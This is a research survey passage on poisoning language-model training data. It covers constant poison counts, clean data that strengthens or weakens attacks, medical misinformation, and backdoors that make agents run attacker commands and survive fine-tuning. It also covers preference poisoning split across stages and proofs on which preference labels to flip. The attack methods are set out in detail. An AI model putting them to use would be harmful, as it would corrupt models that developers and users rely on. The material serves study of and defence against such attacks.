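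GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, showed a similar pattern. For language switching, it took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to push the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. The learning rate made a bigger difference. Raising it sixteenfold with a dataset of 1,000 cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% from 90 to 20. The number needed therefore depends on the training settings, even if the amount of clean data hardly matters.

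The order of the data also mattered. When all the poisoned examples came first, later training on harmless instructions eventually removed the Llama backdoor. When they all came last, 100 examples worked well if the learning rate was constant but failed if it had already fallen close to zero. Twenty examples were enough at the start of training but not at the end, and Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this.

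### From 13 billion weights to a commercial model

A very large model may train on 10 trillion tokens or more. If 250 documents were still enough to poison a model trained on 10 trillion tokens, they would make up about one token in 24 million. An attacker who needed 0.1% of that corpus would have to supply about 6 million documents of the same length. If the number of documents needed does not grow with the corpus, larger models would also be easier to poison, because a bigger corpus draws on more places where an attacker can publish text.

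But a corpus of 10 trillion tokens is almost 40 times as large as the largest one Souly and colleagues used, and the trend may not continue that far. Anthropic notes that the trend also may not hold for more complex behaviours, such as writing insecure code, which earlier work found harder to plant than gibberish. The fine-tuning runs did cover a more harmful behaviour, but they provide little evidence of how many web pages an attacker would need to plant it during pretraining.

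The 72 models also had no realistic post-training, so the main result concerns unfinished models. (*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, a 2026 paper, takes up pretraining poison in finished agents.)

Anthropic argues that the result helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker's main obstacle is getting chosen text into a corpus at all. It points out that an attacker who could guarantee that one page was included could simply make that page longer. But if the number of training steps matters, a longer page would help only if the developer's software splits it into pieces that end up in different batches. Whether an attacker could get 250 chosen documents into a real corpus is a separate question.

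### Clean data is not always neutral

In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, extra clean data had little effect on the attack. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports fine-tuning attacks that become stronger when clean data is added.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, an open model, to answer only in German, and had it write 5,000 number sequences in response to prompts that contained a certain first name. The sequences contained no German. A student model, which started from the same weights and trained only on these sequences, never answered ordinary questions in German. They then added 100,000 sequences that the original model had written for prompts with other names or no name. With this addition, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt contained the first name, and never when it did not.

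More training does not explain the change, because students trained on the poison alone for as many steps gave no German answers. Even twenty times as much poison, without clean data, produced German answers at most 4% of the time. In a dataset of 30,000 examples, the rate was highest, at 58.7%, when 30% of the data was poisoned. It was zero when the data was all clean or all poisoned.

Clarke and colleagues suggest an explanation based on a simple regression model. In the poisoned examples, the number task and the trigger always appear together. Suppose that the strength of the trait (answering in German) is

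$$y=a\,x_{\text{task}}+b\,x_{\text{trigger}},$$

where each $x$ is 1 if that feature is present and 0 if it is not. The poisoned examples require only that $a+b=1$. Training on them alone tends to attribute the trait to the task, which leaves $b$ small, so the trigger has little effect on other questions. Clean examples contain the task without the trait. They push $a$ towards 0 and therefore $b$ towards 1.

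The effect also occurred when the poison was 600 examples with obsolete bird names as answers, rather than numbers with hidden signals. The trait was writing like someone from the 19th century. With the trigger, Qwen3-8B did so in 8.1% of its answers after training on the poison alone and in 71.9% after Clarke and colleagues added 20,000 examples with modern bird names. A minimum amount of poison was still necessary. With a different model, Gemma-3-4b-it, the rate was 77.3% for 600 poisoned examples but 7.7% for 100 in a dataset of the same size.

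These results may limit where the constant count applies, but they don't refute it. The Llama datasets always contained as many refusals without the trigger as poisoned examples, so they already had the contrast that clean data adds here. Pretraining text has it too, since ordinary documents don't contain the trigger and continue normally. A developer who checks a suspicious dataset by training a model on it alone could miss a backdoor that appears when the data is part of a larger mixture.

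Clean data can also weaken an attack. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports this for a fine-tuning attack on models including GPT-4.1 and Gemma-3, and adds that the developer needs enough trusted clean data. In the experiment with upvoted financial news, five times as much ordinary feedback reduced the attack's effect by about 30%. The content of the clean data may therefore matter more than the quantity.

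The poison share does matter if the attacker only wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on text with different shares of corrupted tokens and measured their perplexity on clean text. Compared with an unpoisoned model, the perplexity rose by a fraction of roughly

$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

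where $\varepsilon$ is the poison share and $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and the length of training. Under this relation, adding clean text reduces the damage because it lowers $\varepsilon$. The likely reason for the difference is that a backdoor concerns only inputs with a trigger, about which clean text teaches the model nothing. General damage affects the same predictions that every clean document helps to improve.

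### Medical misinformation

Poisoning a model with false medical claims requires no trigger, but accurate training text on the same subject can counteract them. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (*Nature Medicine*, 2025), Alber, Yang and colleagues tested whether a small amount of misinformation could still affect a model's answers.

Alber and colleagues used The Pile, a public training corpus in which most mentions of medical concepts come from the PubMed research database. They generated 50,000 false medical articles, averaging 600 tokens each, with GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $100. They then trained models with 1.3 billion weights on about 31 billion tokens and models with 4 billion weights on about 105 billion. In one series of experiments, the false articles covered general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, and made up 0.5% or 1% of the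 tokens. In another, they covered only vaccines.

Alber and colleagues' main result is that models became more likely to repeat medical errors when misinformation replaced 0.001% of the training tokens. That share would be about 314,000 tokens (some 520 articles) in the smaller training run and just over a million tokens (about 1,750 articles) in the larger one. For comparison, the 250 gibberish documents contained about 420,000 tokens.

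To judge harm, Alber and colleagues prompted the models with the beginnings of sentences about a medical concept, such as its treatment or risks, and generated at least 30 more tokens. They then reviewed hundreds of passages by hand from both poisoned and unpoisoned models. This comparison is essential because models this small make medical mistakes even without poisoning.

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, a review of medical uses of language models, reports that harmful completions increased by 4.8% when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. This could be a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. Either way, the effect is much weaker than a backdoor that works almost every time, though it could affect any patient who asks about the subject. The prompts that Alber and colleagues print are ordinary sentence openings, so no special wording was needed, although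 the review calls the prompts adversarial.

The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on standard tests, including medical exam questions. These tests cover many subjects, so an error about one vaccine may not change the score. They may also be too hard to reveal much about models of this size.

Alber and colleagues also developed a way to check a model's answers. GPT-4 breaks an answer into simple statements, each giving a relationship between two medical concepts, such as a drug treating a disease. A smaller model matches these statements to the closest entries in a knowledge graph, a database of 416,302 such relationships built from medical literature. If the graph does not contain a statement, the system flags the answer as possibly harmful.

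*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that the check caught 91.9% of harmful passages and had an F1 score of 85.7%. F1 combines the share of harmful passages caught with the share of flags that were correct, so these figures imply that about 80% of the flagged passages were harmful.

The method doesn't require knowing what the poison was, and it may also catch errors unrelated to poisoning. But it depends heavily on the graph. Another well-known medical database that Alber and colleagues tried contained at most about 11% of the true statements. Even with a good graph, the method can flag a correct new finding that nobody has added yet. It also doesn't change the poisoned model, so it protects only people whose questions pass through the check.

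### Poison that never states its target

In the experiments described so far, someone who knew what to look for could have found the planted behaviour in the training text. But in *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt without including either sequence in the data. They intended the method as a defence for dataset owners, who could give a model the secret prompt and tell from its response whether the developer had trained on their data without permission.

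The method uses the direction in which a text changes a model's weights. Bouaziz and colleagues first calculated the change that would result from training on the secret response directly. They then searched for other texts that would push the weights in nearly the same direction, by maximizing

$$\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{secret}},\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{poison}}\big).$$

$L$ is the prediction loss on each text, and $\nabla_\theta L$ is its gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change in the weights $\theta$. The cosine is 1 when the two gradients point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. A model that trains on many such texts becomes more likely to produce the secret response, even though the response never appears in them.

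The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion weights from scratch on 5 or 10 billion tokens, less than 0.005% of which were poisoned. To detect the secret, they checked whether each correct token was among the model's 20 most likely choices, which would happen by chance about once in 2,500 tries. For the largest model, the probability of such a good match without the poison was about $10^{-55}$.

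From this number, the owner could be nearly certain that the model had trained on the data. But the model may not usually write the secret response, since a token can be among the top 20 and still be unlikely. Including the secret directly in the training data was still the most effective way to plant it.

Larger models were more sensitive to the poison, and texts made with a larger model also worked better on a small one. But the attacker needs a trained model similar to the victim's and must know how the victim's software splits text into tokens. Bouaziz and colleagues did not test whether the method works if the two models split text differently, or whether the secret survives post-training.

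Searching the corpus for the secret would find nothing, but the poisoned texts are easy to spot because they are jumbles of unrelated words. Bouaziz and colleagues ran an ordinary quality filter over the data, and it classified every poisoned text as low quality.

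## Experiments that follow poison through later training

Most of the pretraining experiments so far stopped at a model that only continues text. The models people use have also gone through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and often more reinforcement learning, on data that developers control much more closely than web pages. Pretraining poison matters to users only if its effect survives this later training. Souly and colleagues, who used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, write that they did not assess whether such backdoors survive realistic safety training.

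### The first tests, in 2024

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues fine-tuned backdoors into models, including one for writing insecure code, and found that later safety training did not remove them. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024), Zhang, Rando and colleagues point out that this attack took place entirely after pretraining and used a large amount of malicious data, so they poisoned the pretraining text instead.

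Researchers trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch, each on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The poisoned documents looked like chats between a user and an assistant. An outside attacker would not know the developer's chat format, so the researchers used the formats of five other models. They then turned the models into chatbots through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, both with clean data on helpfulness and safety.

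They planted four behaviours, each in a separate set of models:

- **Gibberish after a trigger.** This survived both stages. The poisoned models wrote gibberish in response to up to 100% of prompts with the trigger, and were indistinguishable from unpoisoned models without it.
- **Repeating the prompt after a trigger**, which could expose a company's confidential instructions to its chatbot. This also survived. In all but the smallest model, the trigger extracted more of the prompt than a hand-written attack extracted from an unpoisoned model.
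- **A preference without a trigger**, either for one product over a competitor or for a false answer to a factual comparison. The poisoned models still leaned towards the attacker's choice after the clean training.
- **Complying with harmful requests after a trigger.** This did not measurably survive. The poisoned models gave unsafe answers about as often as unpoisoned ones.

The last result seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*, but safety training may not fully explain it. The poisoned models often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, so the backdoor still had an effect. The models had also trained on only about 5% of the tokens in the full run they were based on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been too weak to learn a pattern as complicated as a coherent answer to a harmful request.

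The researchers also tried smaller shares of poison, but only for the gibberish attack. A share of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%. A share of 0.001%, about a million tokens, still had a clear effect after post-training.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, published in October 2026, describes a more dangerous backdoor, which makes an agent run a command chosen by the attacker. An agent is a language model that acts through tools, in this case by writing commands for a computer to execute.

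The researchers trained three models with the Qwen3 design from scratch, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights. Each trained on the same 100 billion tokens of web text, and in the main experiments 0.1% of this was poison, which comes to about 500,000 short documents. The models then went through three clean stages:

1. Supervised fine-tuning on about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them about command-line work.
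2. DPO on 9,369 pairs of answers about safety.
3. Reinforcement learning on 200 command-line tasks with GRPO, an algorithm that has the model attempt each task several times, scores the attempts automatically, and makes the better ones more likely.

The experiments compared two kinds of trigger. The rare trigger is a string of unusual characters that the attacker has to place where the agent will read it, for example on a web page. The ordinary trigger is any file path that contains a particular company's name. The company's employees would type such paths anyway, so the attacker doesn't need to do anything once the agent is in use.

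For each trigger, the researchers wrote about 1,000 new requests and had the model answer each one 32 times. They counted an answer as a success if it contained the attacker's command. They did not run the commands, but they had another language model check a sample. It judged that 98.5% of the commands produced with the ordinary trigger would have worked, compared with 93.7% of those produced with the rare one.

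### One success in 32 attempts

The study's main figures give the share of requests for which at least one of the 32 answers contained the command. The researchers argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times, and the attacker needs only one success. For a single user making a single request, the share of all answers that contained the command is more informative. Here are both measures after the last training stage, averaged over three runs with different random seeds:

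| Trigger | Model size | Success in a single attempt | Success in at least one of 32 attempts | The same, if every attempt had the same independent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 20% |
| Ordinary | 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 98% |
| Ordinary | 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | nearly 100% |
| Rare | 0.6 billion | 0.1% | 2.1% | 3% |
| Rare | 1.7 billion | 0.4% | 4.0% | 12% |
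| Rare | 4 billion | 1.8% | 10.5% | 44% |

The last column is a calculation from the single-attempt rate $q$, using

$$1-(1-q)^{32}.$$

The measured rates are well below these values, so the successes were concentrated in certain requests and certain training runs. With the rare trigger, for instance, the 4-billion-weight model produced the command in 1.8% of its answers. If that chance had been the same for every request, 44% of requests would have produced the command at least once, but only about 10% did.

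The apparent effect of model size also depends on the measure. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model's any-of-32 rate was seven times the smallest model's, and its single-attempt rate was about seventy times as high.

Results varied widely between seeds. For the 1.7-billion-weight model with the ordinary trigger, the three any-of-32 rates ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%. All three runs of the largest model reached at least 87.9%, so it seems more vulnerable than the other two. With the rare trigger, the ranges for the three sizes overlap or nearly touch (0 to 3.6%, 0.3 to 9.4% and 3.8 to 20.0%), so the trend with size is less certain.

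### What each stage did

In this study, the backdoor mostly appeared during fine-tuning instead of fading. With the ordinary trigger, the 1.7-billion-weight model gave the command for 2.9% of requests after pretraining and 55.9% after supervised fine-tuning. The researchers explain that a pretrained model hasn't yet learned the format in which users talk to the agent, so it can't express what it has learned about the command until clean fine-tuning teaches it that format.

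DPO and reinforcement learning then had little effect on the behaviour. In the largest model, the any-of-32 rate was 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Neither stage trained much against the behaviour, since the DPO pairs concerned harmful requests and the reinforcement-learning tasks were clean.

A developer running ordinary tests would have found nothing wrong. The poisoned models did as well as unpoisoned ones on general knowledge and command-line tasks. Unpoisoned models never produced the command. When the trigger was left out of the rare-trigger requests, poisoned models produced it in at most 0.06% of answers.

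The controls are weaker for the ordinary trigger. Requests with this trigger asked the agent to set up software or equipment, and a command like the planted one is a fairly natural response to such a request. The rare-trigger requests were chores such as checking files and logs, and the researchers had removed any that involved downloading or installing something. Some of the gap between 92.7% and 10.5% may therefore come from the requests rather than the triggers. The reported controls also don't include the same setup requests without the company's name, so it isn't clear how much the backdoor depends on the name rather than on being asked to set something up.

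### Stating a rule or demonstrating it

The successful poison consisted of documents that state a rule. A forum answer, manual page or programmer's note, for example, might mention in passing that the command goes with the trigger. The researchers compared these with documents that demonstrate the behaviour, like those Zhang and colleagues had used. These were chats in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command.

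Demonstrations barely worked, even though they resemble the situation the attacker is aiming for. With the ordinary trigger and the largest model, they led to at least one success in 32 attempts for 3.2% of requests, compared with 92.7% for stated rules. In a single attempt, the rates were 0.1% and 50.9%. With the rare trigger, demonstrations had almost no effect at any model size.

The researchers suggest that a demonstration teaches the model a way of responding in chats, which clean fine-tuning on other chats then overwrites, while a stated rule teaches it something more like a fact. Fine-tuning teaches the agent to use its tools but doesn't contradict that fact, so the agent can still act on it. After fine-tuning, the attack succeeded almost equally often for file paths that appeared in the poison (92.2%) and for new ones (92.0%). This fits the explanation, because the model had learned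 a general pattern instead of a list of strings.

But the experiment doesn't test the explanation directly. The rule-stating documents also came in 50 styles and the demonstrations in only 20, so greater variety could account for some of the difference. The finding doesn't hold for every behaviour either. The gibberish backdoor of 2024 was trained on demonstrations and still survived both later stages.

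Defenders can filter web text for chat transcripts, but a false statement in an otherwise normal manual page is much harder to notice.

### The lowest share that still worked

The researchers also reduced the amount of poison, with one training run per setting. The table shows the results for documents that state a rule, after all three later stages. The lower part of the table covers models that each had a corpus proportional to their size.

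| Model size | Trigger | Training tokens | Poisoned documents | Poison share | At least one success in 32 | Single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | Rare | 100 billion | about 500,000 | 0.1% | 20.0% | 3.96% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 100 billion | 50,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 0.04% |
| 4 billion | Rare | 100 billion | 2,500 | 0.0005% | 1.4% | 0.07% |
| 1.7 billion | Rare | 40 billion | 50,000 | 0.025% | 20.8% | 2.24% |
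| 0.6 billion | Rare | 15 billion | 50,000 | 0.07% | 0.6% | 0.02% |
| 1.7 billion | Ordinary | 40 billion | 2,500 | 0.001% | 0.0% | 0.00% |
| 4 billion | Ordinary | 100 billion | 250 | 0.00005% | 0.0% | 0.00% |

The lowest share that still had an effect was 0.0005%, or one token in 200,000. At that level the agent produced the command at least once for about 14 of the 1,000 requests, and in roughly one of every 1,400 answers. It never did so for the same requests without the trigger, so this very small effect is probably real. Using 2,500 documents worked slightly better than using 50,000, presumably by chance.

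With 250 documents, the backdoor failed in all five settings. This is consistent with the gibberish result, because the documents here averaged about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained an eighth as much text as in the earlier experiment. The behaviour was also more complicated, and the models had gone through three further stages of training.

### Poison split between two stages

A poisoned fine-tuning set can also lose its effect during later preference tuning. In June 2026, Sanderson and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. They then applied preference tuning, using either DPO or a reward model with PPO. They tested Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters and Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion, and read the models' answers to 250 harmful requests.

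Before preference tuning, 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 90%. Clean DPO and clean PPO both brought the rate close to zero in all four models. The preference data came from HH-RLHF, in which people mostly preferred the safer of two answers to a harmful request, so the clean stage trained against the planted behaviour. The trigger never appeared in that training, but it was an ordinary English phrase that did little to distinguish prompts containing it from other prompts. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that compliance with harmful requests was the only backdoor that safety training removed.

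The picture changed when the attacker poisoned both stages with the same trigger. These are the success rates for the smallest Qwen3 model after DPO:

| Poisoned share of refusal examples in fine-tuning | Poisoned share of preference pairs | Poisoned records in total (approximate) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0% | 180 | 0% |
| 0% | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| 0% | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
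| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues add the two percentages and treat the sum as the attacker's budget, so 0.5% plus 1% counts the same as 1.5% of the preference pairs alone. But the first percentage is of 4,500 refusal examples and the second is of a much larger set. The third column converts both into records, assuming the study used all of the roughly 42,500 harmlessness pairs. By this count, splitting the poison has a bigger advantage than they claim, because about 450 records split across both sets had more effect than 640 in the preference data alone. Counting records also explains the last row. They describe this attack as having a larger budget than the one that reached 100%, but it used about a third fewer poisoned records.

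With PPO, poisoning 5% of the reward model's preference pairs had almost no effect on the final model by itself, and the effect of poisoned fine-tuning data disappeared when the reward model was clean. Poisoning both produced a strong backdoor in the larger models, because the fine-tuning data taught the model to write harmful answers after the trigger and the corrupted reward model then rewarded those answers. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model resisted the attack even with 10% of its preference pairs poisoned.

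Rando and Tramèr's attack on PPO worked at 5% but not at 4%, and they used older models and different settings, so the two results are not far apart.

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that preference tuning deactivates a fine-tuning backdoor without eliminating it, but their experiments don't quite show this. In the successful attacks the preference data was also poisoned, so those attacks didn't test whether the backdoor persists through a clean stage. Showing that it remains but is inactive would require finishing the clean stage and then trying to reactivate it. Their three-stage runs came closest to this test, with poisoned fine-tuning, then clean DPO, then PPO with a poisoned reward model. The backdoor did not return in either model they tried, which suggests that clean DPO had largely removed it.

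A backdoor planted during DPO was more durable and persisted through PPO with a poisoned reward model. When two attackers used different triggers, each trigger had its own effect after DPO, and a prompt containing both produced roughly the answers the DPO attacker wanted. Later training data, whether poisoned or clean, seems to override earlier poison.

A developer who tests the effect of poisoning each stage separately would miss the combined attack, because the fine-tuning poison alone vanishes and corrupting 5% of preference pairs alone does nothing under PPO. The attack is hard for an outsider to carry out, since it requires access to two datasets that developers usually guard better than web text.

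### A brand preference that faded

*Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, July 2026) is mostly about how planted web comments reach training data, but the researchers also trained models to see what such comments would do. They tested a subtler form of pretraining poison, meant to make models favour one company over its competitor without a trigger. They used one pair each of car makers, aircraft makers and vaccine makers.

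The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on about 40 tokens per weight, and poisoned 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens. They then applied supervised fine-tuning on clean chat and safety data. To test the models, they used 20 new questions per pair of companies. For each question, they compared two answers that were identical except that the company names were swapped, and measured how often the model assigned a higher probability to the answer favouring the attacker's company. A model with no preference between the companies would score about 50%.

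The table gives the results for a poison share of 0.1%, as the increase over an unpoisoned model of the same size.

| Model size | Increase after pretraining | Increase after fine-tuning | Share of the effect that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
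| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

All five models learned the preference about equally well in pretraining, but fine-tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced the chat format with plain questions and answers or removed the labels. Without labels, the preference almost disappeared in the two largest models.

The pattern is similar but noisier at lower poison shares. With 0.001% poison, the three smallest models kept at least 60% of the effect, and the two largest kept 14% and 21%. But these percentages are ratios of small numbers. An increase of one to three points, measured on 20 questions for each of three pairs of companies, is hard to distinguish from no effect.

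Part of the drop may also come from the change of format. The researchers tested each pretrained model in the format of its poisoned data and each fine-tuned model in the format of the new chatbot. A preference tied to the original format would look weaker in the second test even if fine-tuning had not changed it.

### Why size helped in one study and hurt in the other

The effect of model size is unclear. The agent study found that the backdoor was stronger in larger models, but Graf and colleagues found that the preference was weaker in them. In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that models tend to revert to their pretraining behaviour under further fine-tuning. This tendency grows with size, which would help poison persist in larger models. Of the four behaviours that Zhang and colleagues planted, only prompt repetition was clearly stronger in larger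 models.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found no steady trend with model size. The attacker in this study gives the developer a finished model with a backdoor rather than poisoning the developer's data, but the results still show what clean training does to a planted behaviour. The models were software agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, and the behaviour was again a malicious command. Before clean training, the backdoor worked every time. After clean fine-tuning on similar software tasks, it worked in 8%, 20% and 7% of 100 test cases, respectively, and clean reinforcement learning then changed each figure by at most one percentage point. The largest model also came from a newer series than the other two, so size was not the only difference.

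| Study | Model sizes | Planted behaviour | Trigger | Highest poison share | Measure | Effect of size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* | 0.6 to 4 billion | Running a command | Yes | 0.1% of pretraining text | Written answers | Stronger in larger models |
| Graf and colleagues | 65 million to 1.3 billion | Preferring a company | No | 0.1% of pretraining text | Choice between two given answers | Weaker in larger models |
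| Zhang and colleagues | 604 million to 7 billion | Four behaviours | For three of them | 0.1% of pretraining text | Depends on the behaviour | Stronger for prompt repetition, otherwise unclear |
| Zhan and colleagues | 3 to 30 billion | Running a command | Yes | Attacker supplied the model | Written answers | No steady trend |

The two pretraining studies probably conflict because they measured different things as persistence. Graf and colleagues could compare the preference before and after fine-tuning. In the agent study, the backdoor was mostly invisible before fine-tuning, so there is no starting value for comparison. Its final success rate combines how well the model learned the backdoor in pretraining with how well the backdoor survived fine-tuning. The poison share can't explain the conflict, since both studies found their trends at 0.1%.

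The agent study does allow a comparison between the end of supervised fine-tuning and the end of reinforcement learning. With the ordinary trigger, the any-of-32 rate went from 14.2% to 13.1% in the smallest model, from 55.9% to 51.9% in the middle one and from 92.0% to 92.7% in the largest. All three kept more than 90% of the effect, so size made little difference to how much of it survived reinforcement learning. The large differences between the models were already present after supervised fine-tuning. Larger models may have been better at learning the rule, or at applying it in a chat format that the poison did not contain.

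This would also fit the kinds of behaviour involved. A small model may never learn to connect a file path in a user's request with a command that appeared in manuals and forum posts, because that connection is difficult. Favouring one company's name over another's is easy, and the 65-million-weight model learned it about as well as one twenty times its size. Size therefore made little difference in pretraining and only affected how much fine-tuning changed the model.

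Whether the poison has a trigger probably also affects how well it survives. Clean fine-tuning data almost never contains the trigger, whereas a preference without one affects ordinary answers, which fine-tuning changes broadly. But this can't be the full explanation, because the preferences that Zhang and colleagues planted also had no trigger and remained visible in models of up to 7 billion weights.

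Those two experiments on preferences used almost the same test, but their poison differed in variety. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of companies. If each text had about 50 tokens, filling 0.1% of the largest model's corpus would repeat each one some 26,000 times. Zhang and colleagues spread the same share of poison over 100 different comparisons with 40 questions each, and the agent study used around half a million different documents. Larger models may have memorised the 40 texts more exactly without forming a general preference, and the memorised wording would be of little use once fine-tuning had changed the format. Nobody has tested this, but varying the number of distinct texts at a fixed share would be a simple way to do so.

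Another difference is the length of training. The models in the agent study all trained on 100 billion tokens, which is about 167 tokens per weight for the smallest and 25 for the largest. Graf and colleagues kept the ratio at 40 for every size. Halder and colleagues found that a model's sensitivity to pretraining poison depends on how far its training has progressed as well as on its size, so the agent study's results don't fully separate the effects of the two. In its single runs with corpora proportional to model size, 50,000 documents with the rare trigger led to success rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, with no trend by size.

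The two studies hardly overlap in model size. Most of the decline in remaining preference that Graf and colleagues measured happened between 65 million and 709 million weights, where the agent study tested only its smallest model. Between 709 million and 1.3 billion, the remaining preference rose slightly in the chat format and fell slightly in the other two, but these changes could easily be noise. The agent researchers expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable as their largest one, because the attack's success was still rising at 4 billion weights. They are extrapolating from three model sizes and one planted command to models orders of magnitude larger.

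## Mathematical results on how much poison is needed

When an attack fails in an experiment, a better attack might still have succeeded with the same amount of poison. A mathematical proof can cover every attack of a certain kind and show that none can succeed with fewer than a given number of false labels. But the proof holds only under its assumptions, which usually describe a system far simpler than a real language model.

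Most of the proofs about preference data assume a log-linear policy, in which the probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(\theta\cdot\psi(x,y'))}.$$

Here $\psi(x,y)$ is a list of numbers, called features, that describe the answer, and $\theta$ holds one weight for each feature. Training changes only the weights. The proofs also assume that the dataset is complete before training starts (an offline dataset) and that training continues until the loss is as low as possible.

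This is a reasonable description of a reward model that adds one trainable layer to a frozen language model, but a poor description of a chatbot, because training usually changes the chatbot's features too and developers stop training long before the loss reaches its minimum.

### What one flipped label does

For a pair of answers, let $v=\psi(x,y_w)-\psi(x,y_l)$ be the features of the better answer minus those of the worse one. The DPO loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(z)$, with

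$$z=\beta(\theta\cdot v-b),$$

where $b$ is the log-odds of the better answer over the worse one in the frozen copy, and $\beta$ is the regularization strength in DPO. The gradient of this loss with respect to $\theta$ is

$$g_{\text{honest}}=-\beta\,(1-\sigma(z))\,v.$$

Flipping the label turns $z$ into $-z$, so the gradient becomes

$$g_{\text{flipped}}=\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v.$$

The difference between the two is

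$$g_{\text{flipped}}-g_{\text{honest}}=\beta v.$$

In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) prove that flipping a preference label changes the gradient by an amount that doesn't depend on the current weights $\theta$, so the change is the same at every point in training. They base their attack on this result.

Suppose the two features measure caution and length, $v=(0.6,-0.4)$, and $\beta=0.1$. At the start of training $z=0$, so the honest gradient is $(-0.03,\,0.02)$ and the flipped one is $(0.03,\,-0.02)$. Later, when the model clearly prefers the better answer and $z=2$, the honest gradient shrinks to about $(-0.007,\,0.005)$ and the flipped one grows to about $(0.053,\,-0.035)$. Flipping the label adds $(0.06,\,-0.04)$ to the gradient both times. Training moves the weights against the gradient, so the flip pushes the model towards less cautious,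 longer answers.

This is compatible with the experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues, in which flipping the pairs with the widest margins worked best. A pair can have a wide margin only if $v$ is long and points in a direction that the model has learned to prefer from the honest data, so flipping the pair pushes directly against that preference.

Yang and colleagues note that, for models that are not log-linear, the shift generally depends on the current weights. An attacker could still estimate the effect of a flip, but the estimate would become less accurate as training changed the model.

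### Choosing which labels to flip

Because each flip has a fixed effect, an attacker can add up the effects before training begins. Suppose the attacker wants training to end at certain target weights. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the unpoisoned loss at those weights. Training ends where the gradient is zero, so the effects of the flips must add up to $-g^\dagger$.

Consider a dataset of four pairs, again with $\beta=0.1$:

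| Pair | Feature difference $v$ | Change in the gradient if flipped |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.6, −0.4) | (0.06, −0.04) |
| B | (0.2, 0.6) | (0.02, 0.06) |
| C | (0.5, 0.1) | (0.05, 0.01) |
| D | (−0.3, 0.7) | (−0.03, 0.07) |

If $g^\dagger=(-0.08,\,-0.02)$, the attacker needs flips that add up to $(0.08,\,0.02)$. Flipping A and B does this exactly, and no other combination does.

Four pairs give 16 combinations to check, but 50 pairs give about $10^{15}$. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. Yang and colleagues propose two approximate methods. One uses techniques for finding short vectors in a grid of points. The other repeatedly flips the pair whose effect is closest in direction to the change still needed.

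The researchers tested both methods on 50 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences. Both found the right seven labels to flip, and the retrained model was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the target. But the researchers had constructed the target by flipping seven labels, so they knew a solution existed. An attacker who starts from a desired behaviour may find that no set of flips produces it. The seven flips were also 14% of the labels, and the larger test had only 401 pairs.

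Yang and colleagues also prove a minimum. They assume that no answer's feature list is longer than 1, so $v$ is at most 2 long and one flip changes the gradient by at most $2\beta$. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert}{2\beta}$$

flips. In the example this is 0.41, which guarantees only that one flip is necessary, when the true answer is two. The minimum is loose, but it holds for every possible choice of labels. In a later paper on defence, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, use the constant shift to limit what any set of at most $K$ flips can do.

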